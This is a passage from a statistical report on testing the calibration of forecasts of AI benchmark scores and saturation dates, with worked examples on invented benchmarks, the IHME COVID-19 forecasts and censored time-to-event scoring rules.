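But if all 20 forecasts have the same origin and horizon, the same new models will affect most of them. Suppose again that every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5. The correlation between hits is lower, because a hit depends on the size of an error and not on its direction. For normally distributed errors and 80% ranges it is about 0.16. The earlier formula for the number of independent errors then gives 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.16), or about five. Three hits in five is the same hit rate as 12 in 20, but much weaker evidence:

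| Assumption | Hits | Chance of so few if calibrated | 95% confidence interval for true coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent cases | 12 of 20 | 0.03 | 36% to 81% |
| Information of five cases | 3 of 5 | 0.26 | 15% to 95% |

The tester may conclude that the ranges were too narrow for this set of outcomes, and that a calibrated forecaster could easily have had the same result. The result also doesn't show that the ranges were well calibrated, because a forecaster whose 80% ranges contained only 40% of outcomes in the long run would still get at least three hits in five about a third of the time.

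When the data are worth only five independent cases, only a very low hit rate is convincing evidence of poor calibration. A calibrated forecaster would get two or fewer hits with probability 0.058, and one or none with probability 0.007. One hit in five corresponds to about four in 20. Adding forecasts from other periods helps much more than adding benchmarks at the same forecast origin. With a correlation of 0.16, even a hundred benchmarks at one origin would be worth only about six independent cases.

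### A sigmoid that failed the check: US COVID-19 deaths

In late March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began publishing forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in each US state. Its model assumed that a state's cumulative death rate would follow the Gaussian error function, an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic. Like a benchmark forecast, the model had to estimate a final level, a midpoint and a rate. At first, Wuhan was the only place in the data whose curve had levelled off. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), IHME's account of the revised model in April, reports that the team had tried other S-shaped curves and dropped them because they fitted less well.

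IHME's national forecast of about 81,000 COVID-19 deaths seemed cautious, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000 (*Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States*, 2020). Its forecasts for individual states did much worse. A team of statisticians in Australia and the United States compared the 95% ranges with the deaths that states reported the next day. Up to 70% of the outcomes fell outside the ranges, when about 5% should have.

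The states' outcomes were not independent, since they shared an epidemic and a model, but that dependence can't plausibly explain a failure this large. Even if the states amounted to only five independent cases, a calibrated forecaster would have about a 0.001 chance of missing three or more.

The ranges left out much of the uncertainty. *IHME Model Uncertainty* (2020), an explainer on a statistical blog, lists six sources of uncertainty and says that the original ranges covered only one, the estimation of the model from the data. The ranges omitted the choice of model and random errors in the reported deaths, which correspond to the shape of the curve and the scatter around it. *Caution Warranted* (Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell, 2020) similarly points out that the ranges did not allow for a wrongly specified model or for wrong assumptions about the timing and effect of social distancing. It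 also shows that the forecasts were unstable; for example, on 27 March the model predicted 10,243 deaths in New York, with a range of 5,167 to 26,444. Three days later it predicted 15,546, about 50% more, with a narrower range.

In early April, IHME changed how it calculated the ranges. It held out recent data from each location and used the model's errors in predicting them to estimate the uncertainty, according to a notice reprinted in Manchester Ink Link's *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*. More outcomes then fell inside the ranges, but the statisticians who had tested the first version attributed this to the ranges being wider, since the central forecasts were no more accurate. They also questioned whether such wide ranges were still useful for policy.

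IHME later replaced the model itself. Friedman and colleagues, who were on its forecasting team, report that IHME used the fitted curve alone until 29 April. On 4 May it added a second stage that modelled how the disease spreads, and on 29 May it replaced the curve in the first stage with a more flexible one, a spline. IHME said its projections had risen in May mainly because states were lifting social distancing rules earlier than it had assumed. That explains errors in the long-range totals, but not the next-day misses in the first weeks, when states were still introducing those rules.

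The change in policy also exposed a limit of ranges based on past errors. In late April, the revised model predicted 60,308 US deaths by the end of July, with a range of 34,063 to 140,381. By 20 May, IHME's central forecast was 143,357, above the top of the April range, though it covered an extra month. The errors measured in March and April could not account for what would happen when states reopened. Similarly, errors from a period of steady AI progress are a poor guide to how far off a forecast will be when a new kind of model arrives.

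### Building ranges from past forecasting errors

Past errors are still one of the best sources for a range, because they include the effects of scatter and wrong curve shapes without the forecaster having to model either. The errors have to come from forecasts, since research cited by Farmer and Lafond shows that ranges based on how far a model misses the data used to fit it are too narrow.

Their own backtest of cost forecasts for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many industrial chemicals, shows how to combine errors from many short histories. The researchers made each forecast by extending the average of the last five yearly changes in the logarithm of cost, and they kept the 6,391 forecasts of costs up to 20 years ahead.

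These errors weren't directly comparable, because some costs fluctuate far more than others and long forecasts miss by more than short ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by two numbers. One was the standard deviation of the five yearly changes. The other was

√(h + h²/m)

where h is the horizon in years and m is the number of past changes, here five. The term h is there because random shocks accumulate, and h²/m because the forecaster has only estimated the trend, so an error in it grows every year. The result is 1.1 for one year ahead and 5.5 for ten, so the ten-year range has to be five times as wide.

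If the model is right, the rescaled errors all follow the same distribution, Student's t with four degrees of freedom. Its tails are wider than the normal distribution's because five changes give only a rough estimate of the volatility. Its 95% range extends 2.78 units either side of the centre, compared with 1.96 for the normal.

The simplest version of the model predicted mean squared errors about half as large as the real ones, so its ranges needed to be roughly 40% wider. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to momentum, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a momentum parameter, the same for every technology, and set it to 0.63, the value that best matched the observed errors. The model then predicted the growth of errors well over almost the whole 20 years. The distribution of the pooled errors was also consistent with the predicted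 one, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.21. Progress tended to be slower than forecast at long horizons, but the bias wasn't significant up to 11 years ahead.

This success is partly due to the researchers tuning the momentum parameter on the same errors they used to test the model. When they estimated momentum directly from the cost histories, they got an average of 0.25, and the test rejected that value. They argue that a single parameter estimated from over 6,000 forecasts should be fairly reliable, and that nothing guaranteed a good match at 20 horizons at once. Both points are reasonable, but the forecasts overlap heavily and come from only 53 technologies. The researchers also relied on hindsight when they used the complete histories to exclude 13 technologies, including nuclear power, that had no statistically significant fall in cost.

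### Widening the ranges and testing them again

A benchmark tester can use a simpler version of this method. For each past forecast, the tester divides the absolute error by the distance from the central forecast to the edge of the 80% range. A ratio above 1 is a miss. Suppose 12 of 20 forecasts were hits and the 16th smallest ratio is 1.6. If the tester makes every range 1.6 times as wide, 16 of the 20 outcomes, or 80%, will fall inside.

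The tester chose the factor to produce that 80%, so it is not evidence of calibration. The same procedure would give 80% coverage on these outcomes for almost any forecasting method, even a bad one. It also tends to make the ranges slightly too narrow for new outcomes. If past and future errors are interchangeable, a new ratio has a 16/21 (76%) chance of being no larger than the 16th smallest of the 20 past ratios. Using the 17th smallest raises this to 81%.

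With only five independent errors, the largest ratio gives a range with 83% coverage on average, and the second largest gives 67%. A 95% range needs at least 19 independent errors, so a dozen benchmarks with a few origins aren't enough for one by this method. The tester can pool errors from different horizons and parts of the curve, as Farmer and Lafond pooled errors across technologies, but first has to check that rescaling makes them comparable. If most of the misses are on one side, percentiles of the signed errors work better than a single factor because they shift the range as well as widen it.

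The widened ranges need a test on outcomes that weren't used to choose the widening factor. For example, the tester could set the factor using forecasts whose outcomes were known by the end of 2024, then check coverage on forecasts made from the start of 2025 onwards. The tester should also compare the CRPS of the old and new ranges on these later forecasts, to see whether the better coverage was worth the loss of sharpness. If the new ranges fail and the tester adjusts them again, the later forecasts become tuning data too, and the next fair test needs newer scores.

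## Checking the calibration of predicted saturation dates

Forecasts whose score ranges hold up six months ahead can still miss the saturation date by a year or more, because the curve flattens near its ceiling. For small errors,

error in date ≈ error in score / slope of the curve

The slope of a logistic curve at score y is k × y × (1 - y/L) points a year. In the table, the rate k stays at 2, as in the running example, and only the ceiling L changes.

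| Ceiling | Years from midpoint to 90% | Slope at 90% | Date error from a one-point score error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.10 | 18.0 points a year | 20 days |
| 95% | 1.45 | 9.5 points a year | 39 days |
| 92% | 1.90 | 3.9 points a year | 93 days |
| 90% or less | never | – | – |

The predicted crossing date is more sensitive to the ceiling when the ceiling is closer to the threshold. Lowering the ceiling from 95% to 94% delays the crossing by about six weeks, while lowering it from 92% to 91% delays it by four months. A short history of scores gives a poor estimate of the ceiling, and therefore an even poorer estimate of the date.

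Errors in the date are also lopsided. With a ceiling of 92%, saturation comes 11 weeks early if scores run one point above the curve and 18 weeks late if they run one point below it, and the benchmark never saturates if they run two points below.

### From simulated curves to a distribution of dates

The simulation that produces score ranges can also produce saturation dates if it includes the release dates of future models and records when the frontier first passes the threshold.

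1. Draw a curve that is consistent with the data at the forecast origin.
2. Draw release dates for future frontier models, for example by resampling the gaps between past releases.
3. At each release, take the height of the curve and add random scatter to get a score.
4. Starting from the current frontier score, record the first release that reaches the threshold.
5. If no release reaches it before the simulation ends, record "never".

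After thousands of runs, the share that crossed by each date is the forecast probability of saturation by then.

Nobody can observe a crossing until a developer releases a model and someone tests it. If strong models come out every four months, a curve that passes 90% in mid-June may not produce a score above 90% until mid-October. The average delay is two months. Scatter can have the opposite effect, producing a score above 90% before the curve gets there, or even if it never does. Suppose the curve has levelled off at 89% and each new model's score varies around it with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the deviations are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one of the next five models reaches 90%.

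Scatter also means that almost any simulated benchmark would saturate if the simulation ran long enough. The forecaster therefore has to set a time limit, such as ten years, and "never" then means "not within ten years".

The runs that never cross the threshold have to stay in the distribution. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) do the same with flood forecasts in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*. They take simulated river heights for the next seven days and note when each simulation first passes a flood level. If some simulations never pass it, the probabilities of the flood dates add up to less than 100%, and the remainder is the probability of no flood within the week. For one of their two forecasting systems, at least one simulation stayed below even the lowest flood level in more than 87% of cases.

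If a forecast gives more than a 10% chance that scores will never reach the threshold, its 80% range has no end date, because the latest 10% of outcomes are all "never". The first section's forecast for the invented benchmark gave a 15% chance that scores would never reach 90%. Its 80% range starts in early February 2026 and has no end date. If the chance of "never" is above 50%, the forecast has no median date either.

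It is tempting to skip the simulation and read the date off a single central curve. Suppose three curves are equally likely, all with their midpoint at the start of 2025:

| Ceiling | Rate | Crosses 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.2 | end of October 2026 |
| 95% | 2.0 | mid-June 2026 |
| 89% | 2.6 | never |

The median crossing date is the end of October 2026. But a curve with the median ceiling (95%) and the median rate (2.0) crosses in mid-June, four and a half months too early. Plotting the median score at each date avoids this error because the frontier never falls, and the resulting line reaches 90% at the end of October. It still doesn't show the one-in-three chance that the benchmark never saturates.

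Pimpale and colleagues published distributions of this kind for their three agent benchmarks by fitting their model to 10,000 resampled versions of the data. They warn that the medians may differ from the dates they get by fitting the model to all the data. For the best available scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, they expected a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027. That range extends more than three times as far after March 2026 as before it. On RE-Bench, the AI research benchmark, the range for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

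These forecasts left out the possibility that scores on SWE-bench Verified or Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, would never reach 90%. The researchers fixed both ceilings at 100%, so any rising curve had to pass 90% eventually. The forecasts' long right tails therefore reflect uncertainty about how fast scores would rise, but not about whether faulty or impossible tasks would stop the rise.

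### Why unsaturated benchmarks must stay in the test

Some benchmarks will still be below the threshold at the tester's data cutoff. Their saturation dates are censored, meaning the tester knows only that they fall after the last test. This is likely to be common, since about half of the benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample had not reached high saturation on their index.

Dropping benchmarks that have not yet saturated distorts the comparison between forecasts of early and late saturation. Suppose six benchmarks come out on the same day and saturate after 10, 14, 20, 28, 34 and 44 months. One forecaster predicted 14 months for all of them and another predicted 26. The tester checks after 24 months, when three benchmarks have not yet saturated. The table shows each forecaster's average error in months under four ways of scoring.

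| Method | Fast forecast (14 months) | Slow forecast (26 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until all six have saturated | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| Drop the three open benchmarks | 3.3 | 11.3 |
| Pretend the open ones saturated in month 24 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Replace every forecast or outcome after month 24 with 24 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

The slow forecast is better on the full data, but dropping the open benchmarks makes the fast one look more than three times as accurate. This is because the remaining benchmarks saturated quickly, as the fast forecaster predicted every benchmark would. Treating the open benchmarks as if they saturated on the last day produces a tie. Only the last method ranks the forecasters correctly, because it doesn't penalise the slow forecaster for a difference that can't be observed yet.

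Taggart and colleagues show the same bias with full probability distributions. They simulated the failure times of 10,000 products and compared several forecasters. One gave the correct distribution for the information she had. Another had the same information but expected the last stage of each product's life to be half as long as it was. Once all the failures were known, the correct forecaster had the lower (better) average CRPS, 0.50 against 0.58. After four months, only about 21% of the products had failed, and on those alone the forecaster who predicted failures too early scored better, 0.24 against 0.32.

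They also prove that the last method in the table is sound for medians and other percentiles when all cases share one cutoff. No such method exists for mean dates, because two forecasts can agree completely up to month 24 and still have very different means because of what they predict afterwards. Data up to month 24 can't show which is right. Forecasters who want their forecasts tested should therefore give percentiles or probabilities.

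The cutoff for a benchmark is the last date on which anyone ran a frontier model on it, which may be long before the analysis. If evaluators stopped using a benchmark in early 2025, when the top score was 84%, the tester can't count it as unsaturated in 2026, because newer models might have passed 90% if anyone had run them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) gives a general rule that also covers cutoffs that differ between cases, in which the tester reduces the forecast to what they could have observed and then applies a proper score to the result.

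The rule requires that the cutoff be unrelated to the saturation date, given what the forecaster knew. This condition often fails for benchmarks. Evaluators may drop a test because the top scores are close together near the ceiling, which means it was probably about to saturate. They may also drop it because no model is making progress, which means saturation was probably far off. The tester should record why testing stopped and check whether the result holds both if saturation would have come soon after the cutoff and if it would have come much later.

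### Eight forecasts and their outcomes

Suppose a forecaster fits growth curves to eight invented benchmarks on 1 July 2024 and simulates when each will reach 90%. The tester collects results for models released up to 1 July 2026 and waits until the end of September for late scores. The last column gives the forecaster's probability that the benchmark would reach 90% by the date it did or, if it has not yet done so, by the date of the last test.

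| Benchmark | Saturated by month 12 | Saturated by month 24 | Never | Outcome | Forecast probability by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 2% | month 5 | 35% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 5% | month 8 | 48% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 10% | month 15 | 68% |
| D | 40% | 70% | 15% | month 10 | 33% |
| E | 30% | 60% | 20% | month 7 | 15% |
| F | 10% | 25% | 60% | month 14 | 13% |
| G | 20% | 50% | 25% | open at month 24 | 50% |
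| H | 10% | 30% | 40% | open, last tested in month 12 | 10% |

Scores on benchmark F had seemed to be levelling off at about 88%, so the forecaster gave it a 60% chance of never saturating, but scores passed 90% in month 14. Evaluators stopped testing benchmark H after a year.

The reference model uses only the time that earlier benchmarks took to saturate. It gives every benchmark a 40% chance of saturating within 12 months and a 65% chance within 24.

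### Yes-or-no questions at fixed dates

The simplest valid check is to turn each forecast into a yes-or-no question with a deadline, such as "will this benchmark saturate within 12 months?". If a benchmark was still being tested at the deadline and had not saturated, the answer is a definite no.

Four of the eight benchmarks saturated within 12 months. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the benchmark saturated in that time, 0 if not). Benchmark A contributes (1 - 0.8)² = 0.04, and benchmark C, which did not saturate in time, contributes 0.6² = 0.36. The average over all eight is 0.175, against 0.260 for the reference model, so the growth curves have a skill of 0.33.

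A reliability table groups the forecasts by stated probability and compares each group's average with the share that saturated:

| Stated probability | Benchmarks | Average forecast | Saturated within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 35% | E, F, G, H | 17.5% | 1 of 4 |
| 35% to 65% | C, D | 50% | 1 of 2 |
| Above 65% | A, B | 75% | 2 of 2 |

The observed shares are as close to the forecasts as such small groups allow. One more saturation in the bottom group would have raised its rate from 25% to 50%. The total is slightly more informative. The eight probabilities add up to 3.2 expected saturations, and there were 4. Chance could easily produce that gap even if the benchmarks were independent.

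The 24-month question is harder because nobody knows whether H had saturated by then. Leaving H out gives the growth curves a Brier score of 0.159 and the reference model 0.165. But this brings back a little of the bias from dropping open cases, because a benchmark that saturates early is always counted, while one that doesn't saturate is counted only if testing continues for the full two years.

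The standard correction gives more weight to the cases that could have dropped out in the same way but didn't. *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (Haider, Hoehn and colleagues, 2018) describes it for medical data, where patients leave a study before it ends. Four benchmarks were still unsaturated at month 12 (C, F, G and H), and testing continued on all of them except H. Each of the other three counts as 4/3 of a case to make up for the missing result from H. The growth curves then score 0.175 and the reference 0.173, so the small lead disappears.

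The weights work only if H was a typical member of that group. The tester can check how much this assumption matters by scoring both extremes. If H saturated just after its last test, the growth curves score 0.201 and the reference 0.160. If H was still open at month 24, the scores are 0.151 and 0.198. Which method scores better at 24 months therefore depends on whether H had saturated by then, which is unknown because nobody was testing it.

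Benchmark F accounts for half of the growth curves' total 24-month penalty on the seven benchmarks with known outcomes (0.75² = 0.56 of 1.12). At 12 months it was one of their best forecasts, because the predicted chance of saturation was only 10% and the benchmark had not yet saturated. Taggart and colleagues found similar reversals in their simulation. A well-informed forecaster who predicted failures too late beat a less informed but unbiased one for deadlines up to about six and a half months, but did worse for deadlines beyond seven months. They recommend plotting the Brier score against the deadline. The area under that plot, up to the cutoff, is a version of the CRPS that remains proper with open cases.

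### A log score that uses open cases

The log score can use all eight benchmarks at once, including H. If a benchmark saturated, its score depends on the probability of the period in which that happened. If it is still open, the score depends on the probability that it would be open at its last test:

saturated: -ln(probability of saturating in that period)

open: -ln(probability of not having saturated by the last test)

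With one-year periods, benchmark C saturated in the second period, to which the forecaster had given a probability of 80% - 60% = 20%, so its score is -ln 0.20 = 1.61. The forecaster had given a 50% probability that benchmark G would still be open at month 24, and it was, so it scores 0.69. Benchmark H was still open at month 12, to which the forecaster had given 90%, so it scores 0.11. A forecaster rightly gets little credit for predicting that a benchmark would survive a short period of testing.

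| Benchmark | Growth curve | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| C | 1.61 | 1.39 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| E | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| F | 1.90 | 1.39 |
| G | 0.69 | 1.05 |
| H | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The growth curves do better on average, although F is their worst result. Their penalty on F would have been infinite if they had assigned no probability to ceilings above 90%.

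The 50% probability that G would still be open is the sum of a 25% chance of saturating after month 24 and a 25% chance of never saturating. The score doesn't depend on how the forecaster splits the 50%, and no other score could test the split with these data. A "never" forecast is proved wrong if the benchmark saturates, as F did, but it can't be proved right however long we wait. As a result, the only settled cases among benchmarks with a high "never" probability are the ones that saturated.

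One such failure is weak evidence of miscalibration, since the forecaster gave F a 40% chance of eventually saturating. The evidence would be much stronger if the forecaster had given each of ten independent benchmarks a 60% chance of never saturating and eight had saturated. A calibrated forecaster would see eight or more saturate only about 1% of the time.

Some scores designed for open cases are not proper, including survival-CRPS, which Taggart and colleagues tested. It uses the whole forecast when the event has happened but only the part before the cutoff when it hasn't, so forecasters have an incentive to move probability to earlier dates. In the simulation, the forecaster who predicted failures too early scored better than the one who was right.

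### D-calibration

D-calibration tests the calibration of the whole predicted distribution of saturation dates, whereas yes-or-no questions test only a few dates and the log score mixes calibration with sharpness. Haider and colleagues developed it for patients' survival times. It extends the PIT from the previous section to benchmarks that have not yet saturated.

For a saturated benchmark, the PIT is the number in the last column of the table of forecasts, such as 0.35 for A. An open benchmark's PIT will be higher than the value at its last test, but the tester doesn't know how much higher. If the forecasts are calibrated, every higher value is equally likely, so the tester spreads the benchmark's single count evenly between the value at the last test and 1.

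Haider and colleagues give the example of a patient who had a 25% predicted chance of still being alive when last seen. The patient's PIT value therefore lies between 0.75 and 1. With bins of width 0.1, the patient adds one fifth to the count in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8 and two fifths to the count in each of the two bins above it.

For the eight benchmarks, four bins are enough, and a calibrated forecaster would expect two cases in each. Benchmark G is open at 0.50, so it counts as half a case in each of the top two bins. Benchmark H is open at 0.10, so its count is spread over all four.

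| PIT | Saturated benchmarks | Share of G | Share of H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 2 (E, F) | 0 | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3 (A, B, D) | 0 | 0.28 | 3.28 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1 (C) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 1.78 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Values below 0.5 mean that saturation came earlier than the forecast median. They account for 5.4 of the eight cases instead of the expected four, so the forecasts may have been too late. A chi-squared test comparing the four bin totals with the expected two each gives a p-value of about 0.66. This p-value is rough because each bin has so few cases, but it is far from significant.

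*On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) points out that D-calibration assumes the event will eventually happen. If a forecast gives some probability to "never", the values for cases where the event does happen cannot reach 1. Benchmark F's PIT, for example, could not have exceeded 0.40, because the forecaster gave 60% to "never". If the tester drops the open benchmarks, the remaining values will pile up at the low end even for a perfect forecaster. Keeping the open benchmarks and spreading them over the remaining probability solves this, because that probability includes "never".

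The spreading also makes the test easier to pass. A benchmark last tested just after the forecast adds almost equally to every bin, which flattens the histogram. Haider and colleagues tested six survival models on eight medical data sets. In two of these, 84% and 86% of the patients were open cases, and all six models passed with p-values of at least 0.75. Three of the six failed on the data set with the fewest open cases (17%). A tester with mostly unsaturated benchmarks should therefore expect a pass even if the forecasts are poor.

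Uninformative forecasts can also pass the D-calibration test. One of the six models gave every patient the same survival curve, yet passed on all eight data sets with a p-value of 1.000. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating survival models, adds that D-calibration isn't a proper score, since it yields a p-value rather than a penalty that forecasters could minimise. The test can reveal a problem with a method but shouldn't be used to decide which of two methods is better.

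Passing D-calibration doesn't guarantee calibration at any particular date, either. The best of Haider and colleagues' individualised models passed D-calibration on all eight data sets. It also passed a separate test on all eight at the date by which a quarter of the survival times had ended, but on only three at the date by which three quarters had ended.

### Are the forecasts too late?

Two further checks look directly at the lean towards late dates. mlr3proba's *Van Houwelingen's Calibration Alpha Survival Measure*, a page in the documentation of a statistics package, describes a count that keeps the open cases:

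alpha = number of saturated benchmarks / sum of -ln(1 - PIT)

In this sum, the term for an open benchmark uses its PIT at the last test. The sum is the number of saturations the forecasts implied over the time each benchmark was observed. It is 3.7 for the eight benchmarks, six of which saturated, so alpha is 1.6. A value above 1 means that saturation came faster than forecast, but with only six events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.6.

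*Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) describes comparing the average forecast with the Kaplan-Meier curve, the usual estimate of the share of cases still open at each date. Each time a benchmark saturates, the curve falls by 1/n of its current value, where n is the number of benchmarks still under test. After month 12 the curve stands at 50%. Benchmark H then leaves the test, so three remain. F's saturation in month 14 lowers the curve by a third, and C's in month 15 halves it to 17%. The average forecast was that 37.5% would still be open at month 24.

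The same curve gives the reference model a fair starting point, because it can use earlier benchmarks that haven't saturated.

All the checks of direction suggest that the growth curves predicted saturation too late, but they reuse the same eight outcomes, so their agreement adds little evidence. The forecasts also share one origin, so a single burst of progress could have brought several saturations forward together. The growth curves seem to have been more informative than the reference at 12 months, with no clear advantage at 24 months. The tester has no good reason yet to shift the predicted dates, but shouldn't rely on the "never" probabilities until they have been tested on more benchmarks.

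### How the verdict changes with the threshold

All of this depends on having defined saturation as 90%. The tester can repeat the analysis with the same simulated curves at other thresholds. These are the 12-month forecasts and outcomes at 85% and 95%:

| Benchmark | Forecast for 85% | Reached 85%? | Forecast for 95% | Reached 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | yes | 45% | no |
| B | 85% | yes | 35% | yes |
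| C | 75% | yes | 25% | no |
| D | 60% | yes | 15% | no |
| E | 50% | yes | 10% | no |
| F | 45% | yes | 2% | no |
| G | 35% | no | 5% | no |
| H | 20% | no | 3% | no |

The reference model needs new probabilities as well, here 55% for the lower threshold and 15% for the higher one.

| Threshold | Expected saturations | Actual | Growth-curve Brier score | Reference Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
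| 85% | 4.6 | 6 | 0.121 | 0.228 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 4 | 0.175 | 0.260 | 0.33 |
| 95% | 1.4 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.110 | 0.18 |

The growth curves have their best Brier score at the 95% threshold, where they have the least skill. Almost no benchmark reached 95% within a year, so both the growth curves and the reference model scored well by giving low probabilities. Testers should therefore compare skill across thresholds rather than raw Brier scores.

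The growth curves' lead at 95% also comes entirely from benchmark B. Without it, they score worse than the reference (0.043 against 0.023). The tendency to forecast saturation too late also disappears at that threshold, with 1.4 saturations expected and one observed. The finding that the growth curves beat the reference is therefore fairly solid at 85% and 90% but doubtful at 95%.

For benchmark F, the forecaster's mistake about the ceiling led to a large penalty only at the threshold between the predicted ceiling and the score F actually reached. The forecaster expected F to level off at about 88%, but its best score by month 24 was 92%. For a threshold of 85%, the forecaster had given a 75% chance of saturation within 24 months, so the penalty is only 0.06. At 90%, which F also reached, the penalty is 0.56. At 95%, the forecaster had given a 4% chance and F fell short, so the penalty is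 close to zero.

The tester should fix one threshold in advance, as with the horizon. Results at other thresholds are a useful check but not extra evidence, because they come from the same curves and model releases.

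## When a more flexible curve overfits a short history

The forecaster's worst mistake on the eight benchmarks was expecting benchmark F to level off at about 88%. Ceilings are hard to estimate from a short history, and extra parameters can make this harder. A curve with more parameters can always fit past scores at least as closely as its simpler version, but part of what it fits is noise. It overfits when the closer fit makes its forecasts worse. Benchmark histories are prone to this because they often contain fewer than ten record scores, while the usual S-curves have three to five parameters.

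### Three S-shaped curves

| Curve | Formula | Free parameters | Share of the ceiling at the steepest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | L / (1 + exp(-k(t - t0))) | L, k, t0 | 50% |
| Gompertz | L × exp(-exp(-k(t - t0))) | L, k, t0 | 37% |
| Richards | L / (1 + β exp(-k(t - t0)))^(1/β) | L, k, t0, β | depends on β |

In all three formulas, L is the ceiling and t0 is the date of fastest growth. The Richards curve is a logistic curve when β is 1 and approaches a Gompertz curve as β shrinks towards 0. When β is 3, growth starts to slow only after the curve reaches 63% of its ceiling.

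The parameter β also lets a Richards curve take off and level off at different rates. The curve grows at a rate of k/β a year long before t0, and its gap to the ceiling shrinks at a rate of k a year long after t0. A logistic curve has the same rate in both phases, so a forecaster who has seen only the take-off already has a prediction for how scores will level off.

Each parameter needs different evidence:

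- The rate needs several scores that clearly rise above the noise.
- The midpoint needs scores from after growth has begun to slow.
- The ceiling needs scores from the flattening part of the curve, or outside information.
- The shape parameter β needs both the take-off and the levelling-off.
- A guessing floor, if the forecaster estimates one, needs scores from before models could beat guessing.

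The invented benchmark has a ceiling of 95%, and its scores from the start of 2024 to the start of 2025 are 11.3%, 25.5% and 47.5%. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 95% passes exactly through all three scores, and so does a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of about 350%. Since both curves fit equally well, only the fact that scores can't exceed 100% counts against the Gompertz curve.

### Why early scores hardly constrain the ceiling

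Sandberg and colleagues explain the problem by writing the growth of any S-curve as

growth per year = k × H(y) × y

H is a damping term that falls from 1 when the score y is near zero to 0 at the ceiling. For the logistic curve, H is 1 - y/L, where L is the ceiling. The midpoint comes when H × y is largest. Both the ceiling and the midpoint depend on how H behaves at scores higher than the early ones.

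With a ceiling of 95%, damping reduces the growth rate by 2% at a score of 2% and by 11% at a score of 10%. With a ceiling of 60%, the reductions are 3% and 17%. To tell the two ceilings apart from scores this low, a forecaster would have to detect that small difference. But on a test with 200 questions, a score of 10% has a standard error of 2.1 points, about a fifth of the score.

Without noise, three scores would completely determine a logistic curve. But the true curve may not be logistic, and Sandberg and colleagues give several examples of S-curves that match until late and then separate. In one, two simulated epidemics each spread through a small group and a much larger one. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differ between the simulations, yet both produce the same case counts for 18 days before diverging sharply. A benchmark could behave similarly if its easier questions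 tested recall and its harder ones required long calculations. Progress on the easier questions would then be little help in predicting where scores on the whole test will level off.

Early and late scores help estimate different parameters of a growth curve. Sandberg and colleagues cite an analysis of a growth model in which early data were sensitive to the rate but hardly to the ceiling, and the reverse was true after the midpoint.

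Because the fitted midpoint tends to stay close to the forecast date, and a logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, the fitted ceiling tends to be about twice the current score. A forecaster may therefore predict that a benchmark at 20% will level off near 40%, and a year later, with the score at 35%, that it will level off near 70%. Forecasts of peak oil have a similar history. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have kept predicting an imminent peak since then, while production has continued to rise.

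The paper's main remedy is to use knowledge from outside the data. The researchers tested this with the five-point simulation described earlier, in which the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the true curve had reached only 27% of its ceiling of 1 by the last point. With the growth rate unknown, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When the researchers supplied the true rate, the average was 1.04 and the standard deviation was 0.19.

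Knowing the true rate therefore cut the average bias from 0.12 to 0.04. But if the standard deviations describe the spread between repetitions, individual estimates were no more accurate overall, with a typical error from bias and spread combined of 0.18 without the true rate and 0.19 with it. The starting assumptions also helped, because the analysis treated every ceiling from 0 to 2 as equally likely. The average of that range is 1, which is the true ceiling, so a forecaster could have ignored all five data points and still got the right answer by guessing the average.

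Sandberg and colleagues also discuss several other remedies:

- **Not forecasting from sigmoid fits at all.** They consider this principled but impractical, since people have to make decisions under uncertainty.
- **Waiting until the score passes a third of the ceiling.** This rule of thumb comes from a paper on COVID-19 whose own estimates of the ceiling were far too low. Anyone with a similar underestimate would think they had passed the one-third mark too early.
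- **Using symmetry.** If the curve is known to be symmetric, its second half mirrors its first, so the forecaster can predict the rest once the midpoint has passed.
- **Treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower bound.** This makes sense if damping grows at least in proportion to the score. If damping is strong from the start, the estimate is more likely to be an upper bound.
- **Fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling.** The forecaster Theodore Modis suggested this to counter the usual underestimation.

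They offer no remedy for the midpoint that works from early data alone. The lower bound on the ceiling is fairly useful for benchmarks, because scores can't exceed 100%. A benchmark that is at 30% and still accelerating probably has a ceiling between 60% and 100%. Modis's method is riskier because it is deliberately biased towards high ceilings. It will do badly on benchmarks that stall, and a forecaster shouldn't expect probabilities produced with it to be calibrated.

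### Counting parameters with AIC and AICc

The Akaike information criterion (AIC), introduced earlier, weighs a closer fit against extra parameters:

AIC = 2p - 2 ln(maximum likelihood)

Here p is the number of estimated parameters, which textbooks usually call k. This report uses k for the growth rate. A lower AIC is better, so each extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to offset the penalty of 2 that it adds.

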